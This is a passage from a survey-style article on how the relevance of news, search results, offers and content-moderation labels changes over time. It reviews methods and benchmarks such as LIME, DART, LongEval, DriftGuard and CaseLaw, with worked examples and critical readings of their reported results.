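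A faster source of feedback is the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method in which the model reconsiders its answer after reading the reply, such as a complaint that the user had asked for only a yes or no. Training then makes the words that look wrong in hindsight less likely. This feedback is real and plentiful, but it covers only mistakes that people notice during the conversation, and the buyer of the television won't notice the mistake until the television arrives.

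Recommender systems also train on simulated users, but the simulators tend to predict engagement. The simulator in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) predicted sharply lower interest in related items when the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses a simulator that reproduces users' reactions to items and the point at which they leave, but neither simulator shows whether an item proved worth choosing.

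*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) comes closer by defining regret as the loss a person feels when the option they chose turns out worse than one they passed up. It notes that only a few studies of recommenders take this approach. Measuring regret this way would have revealed the dishwasher error, because it compares the $950 model with the $770 one the chatbot left out.

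## News and search results whose relevance expires or returns

News articles lose their readers quickly. Ryu, Ko and Kim (2025) report in *Is This News Still Interesting to You?* that about 80 percent of articles in MIND, a public dataset of clicks on Microsoft's news service, got their last click within 48 hours of publication. On Netflix, 80 percent of interactions were spread over an average of 32 months.

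A recommender that ignores age will fill the page with stale news. The usual correction is to lower an article's score as it ages. This handles expiry fairly well, but some old articles become useful again, and their age doesn't help predict when.

### How long articles last

Ryu and colleagues define an article's lifetime as the time from publication until it has received 90 percent of its clicks. In Adressa, a dataset from a Norwegian newspaper, the average lifetime was about 10 hours for sport and more than two weeks for consumer news. Lifetimes also varied by reader, and for travel news they were more than four times as long for the slowest quarter of readers as for the fastest quarter.

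The researchers therefore estimated a separate lifetime for each pair of reader and topic. About 90 percent of clicks fell within these lifetimes, compared with 56 percent for a single fixed lifetime. The 90 percent is nearly true by definition, since each lifetime ends when 90 percent of the reader's clicks on the topic have happened. The errors of CROWN, an existing news recommender, are better evidence. Many of the articles it wrongly expected people to click had gone stale for that reader, and only 22 percent were still within the reader's lifetime for the topic.

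Their model, LIME, is an add-on for existing recommenders. It describes each article by its age and the reader's lifetime for the topic, and gives more weight to past clicks on topics like the candidate article's. It then multiplies the article's score by a freshness factor. If F is the lifetime minus the article's age, the factor is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.3F)) while F is zero or more

0.3 / (1 + exp(−0.3F)) once F is negative

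Suppose F is in hours and a reader's lifetime for sport is 10 hours. A match report then keeps 82 percent of its score at 5 hours old and 5 percent at 15 hours old.

The main results use mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the item the person chose. An item in first place scores 1, and one in fourth place scores 0.25. On Adressa, adding LIME to CROWN raised MRR from 0.553 to 0.653. MRR reached only 0.574 with a 36-hour lifetime for every article, and 0.609 with one lifetime per topic. On MIND, the full method raised MRR only from 0.336 to 0.342. MIND has no publication times, so the researchers used the first time an article appeared on anyone's screen, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

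### Why age decay can't bring an article back

A simple age-decay score is

score = relevance × exp(−age / h)

where h sets how fast articles fade. After a time h, 37 percent of the score is left. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, use the same decay for scientific papers.

Suppose a local news site sets h to 10 days and has three articles on a Tuesday morning:

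| Article | Age | Relevance | Decay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football report | 3 hours | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Roadworks story | 8 hours | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| How to make tap water safe | 30 days | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

At noon the water company tells the whole town to boil its water. The explainer is now the most useful article on the site, but its score is still 0.03. Even if the relevance model immediately gave it the maximum relevance of 1, its score would rise only to 0.05.

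Waiting does not reorder the three articles. After another t days, decay has multiplied all their scores by the same factor, exp(−t / h), so they keep their order while new articles enter above them. If each topic has its own lifetime, a slow-fading explainer can overtake a fast-fading football report, but the timing depends only on their ages and lifetimes and would be the same if the water were clean.

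LIME has this limit too, because its freshness factor never exceeds 1 and only falls as an article ages. Its test also used one week of Adressa clicks, which is too short to show whether an article found new readers after a month.

### Re-ranking on events and queries

To bring the explainer back, the system needs an input that changes at noon. Let m, between 0 and 1, measure how closely an article matches something that is happening now. A site could estimate m from a jump in searches, a burst of new articles on the same subject, or a tag that an editor adds by hand. It could then re-rank its articles by

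score = relevance × max(exp(−age / h), m)

If m is 0.9 for the explainer and zero for the other two, the explainer scores 0.54 and moves to the top. When the company lifts the notice, m drops to zero and the explainer's score returns to 0.03 without any retraining.

This rule can fail in several ways. A popular film about poisoned water might cause the same jump in searches. The explainer's advice might have gone out of date during the month, so the site would promote a mistake when readers most need correct advice. Re-ranking only reorders what an earlier stage has retrieved, so it can't promote the explainer if the site has already discarded everything older than a week.

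A search engine can also use the query, which tells it what the person wants. Wu and Yang use simple rules to sort queries into those about current developments, those looking for a survey of a field, and those looking for foundational work. For the first group, they give more weight to recent papers and papers with novel terms. For the other two, they give more weight to the term 1 − exp(−age / h), which rises with age, so a classic can outrank a new paper. This sensibly avoids favoring new papers for every query, but it doesn't detect events. A query about tap water would fall in the same category on Monday and on Tuesday afternoon, whatever happened in between.

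### Forecasting a shift before it arrives

Some changes in relevance happen on a schedule. *DART* (Nayak, S and Kaveri, 2026) describes a system from Amazon for ranking promotional offers on a shopping site, such as a discount for customers of a particular bank. In the weeks before a big sale, fewer people use an ordinary "5 percent off" offer on clothes because shoppers are waiting for a better one. The offer hasn't changed, so a ranker that uses only the offer's features can't account for the drop.

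DART adds a forecaster that predicts three days ahead. Single offers come and go too quickly to forecast, so it predicts how often customers will use the offers from each bank or other financial partner. It also estimates its uncertainty by running several versions of a model and measuring how much their predictions differ. The predictions differed most just before and after major sales.

The ranker then combines its own estimate with the forecast. The real system does this with long lists of numbers, but with one number for each the formula would be

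score = 0.25 × ranker's estimate + 0.75 × forecast / γ

where the system learns how to set γ from the uncertainty. A large γ shrinks the forecast's influence. Suppose there are two offers:

| | Ranker's estimate | Forecast | Score if γ = 1 | Score if γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Offer B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

When the forecast is reliable, B comes first. When it isn't, the order goes back to what the ranker would have chosen alone.

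Nayak and colleagues tested several versions on Amazon's records around a major sale. The table shows the change in MRR compared with the ordinary ranker.

| Version | 3 days before | During the sale | 3 days after | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker with past usage rates | −1.63% | +7.95% | −3.52% | +0.54% |
| Ranker with exact rates for the current day | +2.53% | +6.19% | +1.32% | +0.09% |
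| DART without uncertainty | +7.04% | +9.63% | +0.67% | +0.85% |
| DART | +7.37% | +11.11% | +1.85% | +1.57% |

Past usage rates improved results during the sale but worsened them before and after it, when customers' recent behavior was a poor guide to what they would do next. DART even beat a ranker that knew the current day's rates exactly. Forecasting further ahead worked less well, and with a 30-day forecast the gain during the sale fell to 3.59 percent.

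DART's gain over the whole test is surprisingly small. It is lower than the gain in any of the periods reported separately, including the 4.60 percent gain on a sample of ordinary days. Either the remaining days went much worse or the researchers averaged the figures differently.

The paper's abstract also reports a gain of about 22 percent on Coveo, a public shopping dataset, but that figure is for a version that keeps updating its forecaster as data arrive, which the researchers consider too resource-intensive to run live. The version they would deploy raised MRR on Coveo by about 5 percent. A month-long live test at Amazon showed a gain of about 6 percent, but it compared personalized rankers in general with simpler methods, so it isn't direct evidence for DART.

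Forecasting suits sales because they recur on dates the shop knows. A forecasting model trained on past months would have had no basis for predicting the contaminated water on Tuesday, so a news site still needs a way to detect events as they happen.

### LongEval: testing search on successive snapshots

A search engine's documents and queries change all the time. LongEval, a yearly competition at the European conference CLEF, measures how well search systems perform as these changes occur. The organizers build a series of snapshots of a search collection, each with its own documents, queries and relevance judgments. Teams train a system on the early snapshots, and the organizers score it on later ones.

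*LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation with 19 teams and two tasks. The web task used monthly snapshots from the French search engine Qwant. Teams trained their systems on 19 million documents from June 2022 to February 2023, and the tests covered March to August 2023. The science task used two snapshots of CORE, a large collection of open-access research, one from late 2024 and one from January 2025.

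The main score was nDCG@10, which adds up the relevance of the first ten results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the sum by the highest possible total. If the only relevant page is in third place, the score is 0.5.

To measure change over time, the LongEval (2025) task page proposed the relative drop in nDCG from one snapshot to another. But a drop could just mean that the later queries were harder. The final report therefore added two measures that compare each system with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, with more weight for rare words. For an early snapshot and a late one:

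- Relative drop = (early score − late score) / early score
- Delta relative improvement = early percentage lead over BM25 − late percentage lead
- Effect ratio = late lead over BM25 in points / early lead in points

A system from the team RACOON scored 0.546 in March and 0.368 in August, while BM25 went from 0.282 to 0.254. The system's relative drop was 33 percent, compared with 10 percent for BM25, so harder queries probably explain only part of it. Its lead over BM25 shrank from 94 to 45 percent, a delta relative improvement of 0.49, and its effect ratio was 0.43. (The organizers' own figures differ slightly because they left out queries for which BM25 found nothing.)

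The table shows nDCG@10 for some of the web systems.

| System | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system from the team RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 |
| Baseline that boosts pages with past clicks | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 |
| Best system from RACOON | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 |
| BM25 with a boost for time-dependent queries | 0.216 | 0.229 | 0.203 |

A measure of how much a system's score changes is useful only alongside the score itself. RACOON's system lost a third of its score and still came third in August, while a multilingual system more than doubled its score, from 0.034 to 0.073, and came last.

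Nearly every web system got worse by August, but their ranking hardly changed. Cancellieri and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.93 between March and May and 0.89 between March and August, so a buyer who chose a system based on the March results would still have had a good one in August.

In the science task, tau was only 0.50. Three systems that searched the full text of papers rose from fifth, sixth and seventh place to the top three. But most of the January queries were new, so the change may have come more from the queries than from the passage of time.

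*DS@GT at LongEval* (Miyaguchi, Afrulbasha and Pramov, 2025) describes a system that retrieved pages with BM25 and then reordered them by general relevance, using a neural model that reads the query and the page together. In the official results, reordering raised the August score from 0.280 to 0.334. It worked much better than an attempt to boost time-dependent queries, which used a language model to identify them and did worse than plain BM25 in every month shown.

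### Publication dates and citations in 2026

In 2026 LongEval grew to four tasks (CLEF, 2026): scientific search, topic extraction from query logs, user simulation, and using a language model to write answers from retrieved documents. Wu and Yang report the official scientific search scores for their own systems and the organizers' baselines on snapshots covering three periods of 2025.

| System | March–May | June–August | September–November | Relative drop |
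|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on titles and abstracts | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 | 0.481 |
| Neural search on titles and abstracts | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 | 0.452 |
| BM25 on full text | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 | 0.445 |
| Full text plus publication dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 | 0.368 |
| Full text plus dates and citations | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 | 0.368 |

Publication dates helped most in the last period, when the score was 18 percent higher than with full text alone. Citations added nothing, and the last two rows are identical to three decimal places, so the citation data probably moved very few papers. Wu and Yang suggest that their citation records may have been too sparse, so better records might still help. They didn't test whether the gain from dates was statistically significant.

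Using dates to rank search results can make the ranking much worse if the system gives them the wrong weight. In Wu and Yang's development tests, a simple date-based re-ranking cut full-text BM25's score from 0.330 to 0.009. The relevant papers were still among the thousand retrieved, but the re-ranking moved them far down the list. The same method raised a neural system's score from 0.282 to 0.307.

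Wu and Yang attribute the collapse to poor calibration. Suppose, for example, that the top candidates' relevance scores all lie between 0.9 and 1, while their date scores range from 0 to 1. If relevance gets 80 percent of the weight and dates get 20 percent, relevance can change the total by at most 0.08 and dates by up to 0.20. The dates then largely decide the order despite their small weight.

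The two researchers also propose a rule for when to refresh a search index. The system checks once a week and updates the index if new papers are arriving at more than three times the usual rate. It also updates the index if at least 80 percent of the indexed papers are old and the live collection is at least 3 percent larger than the index. The rule triggered eight updates, seven of them for bursts of new papers.

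However, the rule responds to drift in the items rather than drift in the correct judgments. For the training queries that could be checked, every relevant paper dated from before March 2025, so refreshing the index that spring would mostly have added papers that answered none of those queries.

### How time changes which recommender looks best

Most researchers report a recommender's accuracy as a single number. In *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Scheidt and Beel (2021) found that 89 percent of 55 algorithm-evaluation papers from a 2020 conference did this. To find out what a single number leaves out, they tested six algorithms on ten datasets of ratings from MovieLens, Netflix, Amazon and Yelp. They repeated each test every month or year as the data accumulated.

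Accuracy changed over time on 90 percent of the datasets, and the ranking of the algorithms changed on 60 percent. On Amazon's toy ratings, the ranking kept changing until the tenth year. Most of the changes came early, while the datasets were small, and the ranking on large datasets was fairly stable.

The test can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of more data, because the amount of data grew over time. At each step it also held back the last 20 percent of every person's ratings instead of using one cutoff date. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that, without a common cutoff, a model can recommend items that didn't yet exist at the time of the test. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025), a study of book recommendation, avoids the first problem by testing on successive two-month windows and training each time on the two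 years before, so the training period stays the same length.

How much history to train on is a separate choice, and for news it can be very little. Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals (2022), in *Are We Forgetting Something?*, trained recommenders on all the data before a cutoff and, separately, on only the most recent part. The table shows nDCG@10, in percent, for three of these recommenders on a week of Adressa data.

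| Algorithm | All the data | Recent data only | Length of recent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular articles | 0.37 | 12.57 | 1 hour |
| Articles read by similar audiences (ItemKNN) | 0.44 | 5.40 | 5 hours |
| Neural network for sequences of clicks (GRU4Rec) | 4.06 | 3.87 | 121 hours |

The neural network was the best of the seven algorithms tested with all the data, but a list of the most popular articles from the last hour did best with the recent data. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.71, so choosing an algorithm by its full-history results would tend to favor those that did worse with the recent data.

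The researchers then tried shorter windows in the popular-article boxes on two live news sites. On one site, cutting the window from three hours to one raised the click rate by 7 percent over three days. On the other, a two-hour window beat windows of six and ten hours by 7 to 8 percent over two weeks.

On data from a cosmetics shop, by contrast, most algorithms did best with nearly all of the four months available, and on two of the three retail datasets the amount of history made little difference to most algorithms. These results are closer to Koren's finding that giving old film ratings less weight made predictions worse. The right amount of history probably depends on how quickly items expire, so a team should measure it for each service.

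Short windows usually reduce the number of items a system recommends, because an article with no clicks in the window can't appear. One method recommended 41 percent of the Adressa articles when it used all the data and 23 percent when it used only the last 18 hours. With a one-hour window, the explainer about tap water will be among the most popular articles by one o'clock if hundreds of people find it through a search engine after the noon announcement. If nobody finds it outside the list, it will never be recommended.

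### Clicks as a measure of relevance

LongEval's relevance judgments also come from clicks. Miyaguchi and colleagues explain how this works for Qwant. The method assumes that people read a list of results from top to bottom, so it counts only the times when a page appeared at or above a result that somebody clicked. For each query and page, it then calculates

estimated relevance = clicks on the page / number of those appearances

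If a page appeared 40 times in such positions and got 10 clicks, its estimated relevance is 0.25. The organizers convert these estimates into three grades, from "not relevant" to "highly relevant".

The method avoids penalizing pages that people probably never looked at, but it can't score a page that Qwant never showed. If the old ranking kept the water explainer on the fifth page of results, the explainer would have few or no clicks. A new system that moved it to the top would get no credit, and might score worse than one that left it there. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) makes the same criticism of recommender research. Statistical corrections can adjust for how often the old system showed an item, but they can't correctly evaluate relevant items that people never saw.

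This may also partly explain why the baseline that boosts pages with past clicks did well. Pages that Qwant ranked highly in February got clicks, stayed visible, and got clicks again in March. Some were surely good, but click-based labels can't separate quality from visibility.

Sudden events are also rare in the Qwant data because the organizers wanted topics that would stay popular over the whole period, such as water, taxes and climate change. They checked the topics' popularity with tools like Google Trends, and kept only the most frequent queries that had at least ten relevance judgments. A question that thousands of people ask for two days and then never again is therefore unlikely to be included.

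Monthly averages would hide bad answers to such a question. If a search engine gives bad answers about tap water for 20 hours after the announcement, those hours are less than 3 percent of the month, and only a small share of the searches made during them are about water.

### Following the same article through an event

A test of whether systems bring back the right items would have to start from events with a known time, such as a product recall or a boil-water notice. Researchers would collect articles that were already online when each event happened. Some should rise in the rankings afterward, such as an explainer, while others should fall, such as a page that says the town's water is safe to drink. A third group should keep its rank, so that the test can detect systems that also move articles the event doesn't affect.

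People would then judge each article for the same query before the event, just after it, and once it was over. They would use only what was known on each date, and they wouldn't see how any system had ranked the article. The systems would run on data frozen at the same moments, and the researchers would measure:

- the time from the event until the article reaches the first ten results
- the number of searches in the meantime that should have included it and didn't
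- the number of unaffected articles that moved
- the time the article takes to drop again after the event

Suppose a health warning about tap water makes an old explainer relevant again, and 500 people an hour search for advice. One system retrains overnight and brings the explainer back after 20 hours, by which time 10,000 people have searched without finding it. Another re-ranks results in response to events and brings it back after one hour, so only 500 people miss it, but it also brings back four old articles about water bills. The second system is clearly better for a health warning, though for celebrity news the irrelevant results might outweigh the benefit of speed.

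In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) propose a related test for models that are regularly retrained. It measures how well a model keeps old patterns (stability) and how quickly it adapts to new patterns or to old ones that return (plasticity). Their method profiles whole models. Following single articles as well would let researchers link a change to a known event and judge whether it was justified.

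Human judging would take the most work. With 50 events, 20 articles per event and three dates, the test would need 3,000 judgments. The training data for LongEval's 2025 science task had 4,262 judgments, but a program produced those from clicks.

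## Hate speech classifiers when language and rules change

A hate speech classifier can go out of date because people start using a word differently or because the platform changes its rule. "Gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult, so a post that calls somebody a gammon can now be abusive under an unchanged rule. A platform can also decide to allow a post it used to remove, even though the words still mean the same thing. When usage changes, the classifier needs examples of the new usage, but when the rule changes, it needs new labels for old examples or a way to take the new rule as input.

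### Scores from 2017 to 2022

Insults like "gammon" are hard to catch because people still use the words in their harmless senses. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled 19 such words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", from more than 20,000 candidates. A filter that uses a fixed list of banned words must either miss these insults or flag harmless uses too, such as "snowflake" in a weather report.

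In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 language models handle such changes. The models had to identify the hateful posts among English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a Singapore dataset.

The main score was macro F1. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags. F1 combines the two:

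F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for all other posts. Suppose 30 of 100 posts are hateful. Model A flags 40 posts, 20 of them correctly, and Model B flags nothing. Both models classify 70 posts correctly, but their macro F1 scores differ. Model A has an F1 of 0.57 on hateful posts and 0.77 on the others, for a macro F1 of 0.67. Model B has 0 and 0.82, for a macro F1 of 0.41.

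The table shows the F1 scores of five models in the first and last years.

| Model | Hateful, 2017 | Hateful, 2022 | Other, 2017 | Other, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| mT0-large | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Perspective API | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| FLAN-T5-small | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Scores also rose and fell between those years. Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, fell to 0.35 on hateful posts in 2018 and returned to 0.51 in 2021. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older associations between words and so miss newer insults.

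The last row of the table suggests another explanation, which is that hateful posts may have become less common in the sample. FLAN-T5-small never correctly flagged a hateful post and probably flagged nothing at all, like Model B. If so, its score on the other posts depends only on how common they are, and it implies that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample in 2017 to about 29 percent in 2022. Such a drop lowers the F1 on hateful posts even if a model's error rates stay the same. For example, Model A would score 0.68 on hateful posts instead of 0.57 if half of all posts were hateful.

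GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught roughly 81 percent of hateful posts in both years, while the share of non-hateful posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31 to 36 percent. Much of the apparent decline therefore probably comes from the changing mix of posts, and the yearly scores are weaker evidence about language than they seem.

### New words and old benchmarks

The second test isolates vocabulary better. It used 341 pairs of Reddit sentences that differ in one expression, where the second sentence has a word or sense that emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". Both sentences in a pair have the same meaning, so a classifier should give them the same verdict. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10 percent of pairs, with FLAN-T5-large the highest at 16 percent. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4 percent of pairs and Perspective API on 2.9 percent.

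Some of these changes may reflect a general sensitivity to wording. Palla and colleagues found that rephrasing a hate speech policy for human annotators could raise a model's accuracy on hate by about five points, with no new words involved. Three models never changed their verdict, but only because they gave every sentence the same label, so a low rate of changed verdicts isn't always a good sign. GPT-4o was the newest model in the test, so current models may do better.

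Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the models on four fixed benchmarks, whose test sets stay the same from year to year, and compared those rankings with the ones from their own two tests. The rank correlations ran from −0.28 to −0.15 for the yearly test and from −0.31 to 0.19 for the new-word test. With so few models, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero. The researchers conclude that fixed benchmarks are an unreliable guide as language changes.

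However, the order of the models barely changed over the six years. The 20 models' rankings by published macro F1 for 2017 and for 2022 have a correlation of about 0.89. This resembles the French web search test in LongEval, where most systems got worse but kept their ranks. The age of the benchmarks therefore can't be the main reason for the mismatch. The benchmarks also differ from the Singapore posts in slang, targets and definitions of hate, and they agree only moderately with one another (0.36 on average). Before choosing a classifier by its benchmark rank, a platform should test it on the platform's own recent posts.

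### Detecting a change that the average hides

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, propose a system that decides when to retrain a classifier and what to retrain it on. It compares each new batch of comments with an older reference batch, using five monitors:

- Text drift: how far the mix of short character sequences has moved.
- Identity harm: whether attacks on people's identity have become more common or more severe.
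- Uncertainty: whether the classifier's probabilities have moved closer to 50 percent.
- Toxic risk: whether the classifier predicts more toxicity than before.
- Missed harm: whether toxic comments that the classifier lets through make up a larger share of all comments.

Any one monitor can trigger retraining. In the first test, the researchers trained a classifier on earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset and ran it on comments from 2017. Text drift was 0.0775, far below the alarm level of 0.30. But the rate of identity attacks rose by 3.25 percentage points and missed harm rose by 1.23 points, both above their alarm levels of 0.5 points.

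In 10,000 comments, that is 325 more identity attacks and 123 more missed toxic comments. Most other comments read much as before, so the overall mix of text hardly changes. The classifier's average toxicity estimate didn't rise either, because the classifier gives low scores to the attacks it misses.

The alarm level for text drift may be too high, though. In a second test, Xin and colleagues moved a classifier to a completely different dataset, DynaHate, which people wrote to expose the weaknesses of hate speech models. Text drift reached 0.2796, and the alarm still didn't go off. A lower setting might have caught both changes but also raised more false alarms.

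### Choosing comments for retraining

Once an alarm goes off, DriftGuard picks 800 recent comments:

- 280 toxic comments that the classifier rated least toxic
- 200 identity attacks that it was likely to miss
- 200 harmless comments that it rated most toxic
- 120 comments about which it was least certain

The harmless comments make the classifier less likely to flag everything. Retraining takes little compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights and the final layer. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the classifier on 800 random comments, balanced between toxic and harmless.

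| | Recall, Civil Comments | Accuracy, Civil Comments | Recall, DynaHate | Accuracy, DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 84.5% | 81.5% | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| Random comments | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 58.6% |
| DriftGuard's choice | 87.8% | 83.3% | 85.2% | 60.1% |

On Civil Comments, missed toxic comments fell from 7.7 to 6.1 percent of all comments. The paper gives 5.0 percent for the random method, which would make that method better, but the figure doesn't match the recall in the table. About half of the test comments were toxic, so a model that misses 15 percent of them misses about 7.5 percent of all comments.

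The DynaHate result is less impressive than the jump in recall suggests. The published figures imply that the classifier flagged about 63 percent of harmless posts before the update and 71 percent after it, so part of the gain came from flagging more posts, whether harmful or not. No platform could let such a classifier remove posts automatically.

Xin and colleagues also had the correct labels from the start. On a live platform, the missed comments may not have labels yet. The researchers suggest that the missed-harm monitor could then use later reviews or indirect signs, such as high-risk words or disagreement between models, but they didn't test these substitutes.

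### Changing the rule by relabeling old cases

A monitor that checks only posts can't detect a rule change, because the posts may be the same as before. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) gives two sample policies. One removes only posts that explicitly dehumanize people and leaves up slurs used without that intent, while the other removes any slur. If a platform switched from one to the other, the correct label for many posts would change immediately.

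CaseLaw, the system that Lu and colleagues built at Xiaohongshu, avoids this problem by keeping the rule in its library of decided cases, whose verdicts count as votes on similar new posts. First, a model called NoteCap describes the new post using its text, images, video and a transcript of any speech. It copies out roughly six to eight passages that might matter for the verdict and adds a short statement of the post's main claim, topic and style of expression. The original wording matters because a summary could leave out the insult.

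A second model then turns the description into a list of numbers, and the system finds the 16 cases with the most similar lists. Cases with only implicit signs of hostility must be more similar than others to count in the vote, and the system breaks ties by average similarity. When the rule changes, moderators search the library with keywords and example posts to find the cases they need to relabel.

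Suppose a woman posts that her ex-husband never paid his share of the rent. Nine of the 16 retrieved cases are similar enough to vote, five for "medium risk" and four for "safe". The platform then exempts factual complaints about one particular person, and moderators relabel three of the five "medium risk" cases as "safe". The next post like hers gets seven votes for "safe" and two for "medium risk".

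That exemption is one of four that Lu and colleagues used to simulate a rule change. The others cover emotions without hostility (such as missing somebody), constructive views about relations between men and women, and general legal information. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table shows recall on the test posts, averaged over four risk levels. Average precision was within a point of recall in every case.

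| Method | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the policy, without examples | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Model with examples from a library that never changes | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on labeled posts | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned model with retrieved examples (Class-RAG) | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

Lu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the new labels, but its score suggests that they didn't. If the model still classified 77 percent of the unchanged posts correctly and got nearly all the changed ones wrong, it would score about 61 percent, not far below its actual 65.6. The test therefore shows that editing the library works much better than leaving a trained model alone, but not how CaseLaw compares with a model retrained on the new labels. The fairest comparison is under the old rule, where CaseLaw led the fine-tuned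 model by about seven points.

Editing the library also takes a lot of human work. Twenty moderators labeled the posts, and a fifth of the labels changed, which would mean about 8,000 corrections in a library of 40,000 cases. A smaller library is easier to maintain but less accurate. Macro F1 was 0.64 with 1,000 cases and 0.84 with the full library. Macro F1 also fell to 0.69 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, because common labels can win votes just by having more cases.

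### Classifiers that read the policy

A model that reads a written policy needs no relabeling. In the Xiaohongshu test, its accuracy fell the least among the four alternatives to CaseLaw when the rule changed, but it was also the least accurate, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

Written policies did better in a test on Bluesky posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labeled 4,000 posts by hand and gave models either the platform's policy or examples of its past decisions. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 on violations when given the policy and 0.59 when given typical examples. Bluesky's own system had an F1 of 0.22 because it caught only 12 percent of violations, though it flagged no acceptable posts. Only 27 posts in the sample broke the rules, so these scores could easily shift by several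 points in another sample.

The examples also made an open model, Gemma 4, more than six times slower and nearly tripled the cost of using Gemini.

In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, examples chosen for their similarity to the post did worse than typical ones, which seems to contradict CaseLaw. The likely reason is that they supplied ten examples of each kind of violation but only ten safe posts in total, and the models then flagged too much. In CaseLaw, safe cases also count toward the vote, and cases that aren't similar enough are excluded.

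*LPG* (2026) tested a change of policy, which Majumdar and colleagues did not. The researchers deleted only the rule that a text broke and kept the rest of the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" 64 percent of the time, and a version that reasons before answering did so 82 percent of the time. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained specially for moderation, switched only 36 percent of the time. A platform that withdrew a rule and edited its classifier's prompt could therefore keep flagging many posts it now allows.

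*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) gives a model credit for an image only if the model reaches the right verdict under both of two policies that require different verdicts, so a model that ignores the policy gets no credit.

Training can make models follow the policy more closely. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small model on the same texts under policies that contradict one another. The model can't learn that a particular slur is always a violation, because the answer depends on the policy it is given. On hate speech, it reached an F1 of 0.91 with policies and texts it hadn't seen in training, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o. On an outside dataset, the two tied at 0.84. The tie is probably the better guide to how the models compare, because the lead authors work for Zentropi, the company behind the small model.

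The method needs very clear policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept rewriting each policy until two differently worded versions produced nearly the same labels (an F1 score above 0.9). A policy such as "Remove offensive content about protected groups" would fail because readers disagree about what is offensive.

Retraining is still useful. TechInformed reports that OpenAI, which released the policy-reading model gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, cautions that classifiers trained on large labeled datasets can do better on some complex risks. Policy-reading models are also slower. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content in areas such as self-harm, and a policy-reading model to judge it. That arrangement suits a rule that becomes more lenient, but if a rule becomes stricter, the fast classifiers may never pass on the posts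 it now forbids.

### When the human reviewers drift

All of these systems use human verdicts as the standard, and human verdicts change too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labeling project whose accuracy dropped by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

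Such changes matter for systems that learn when to pass a post to a person. The best policy is to pass it on whenever

reviewer's current chance of being right ≥ classifier's chance of being right

If a reviewer is right 90 percent of the time in the morning but 80 percent in the late afternoon, a classifier that is 85 percent sure about a post should ask that reviewer only in the morning. Earlier systems typically assumed that a reviewer's accuracy stayed the same all day. Mou and colleagues' system learns how accuracy usually changes over a session and also tracks whether the reviewer's recent answers were correct.

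They tested it on 24,783 tweets with simulated reviewers. Accuracy rose from 90.7 to 92.1 percent with a reviewer who steadily got worse, and from 93.0 to 93.9 percent with one who improved with practice. The gains are modest, and they might be larger or smaller with real moderators, because the researchers chose how the simulated reviewers changed over time.

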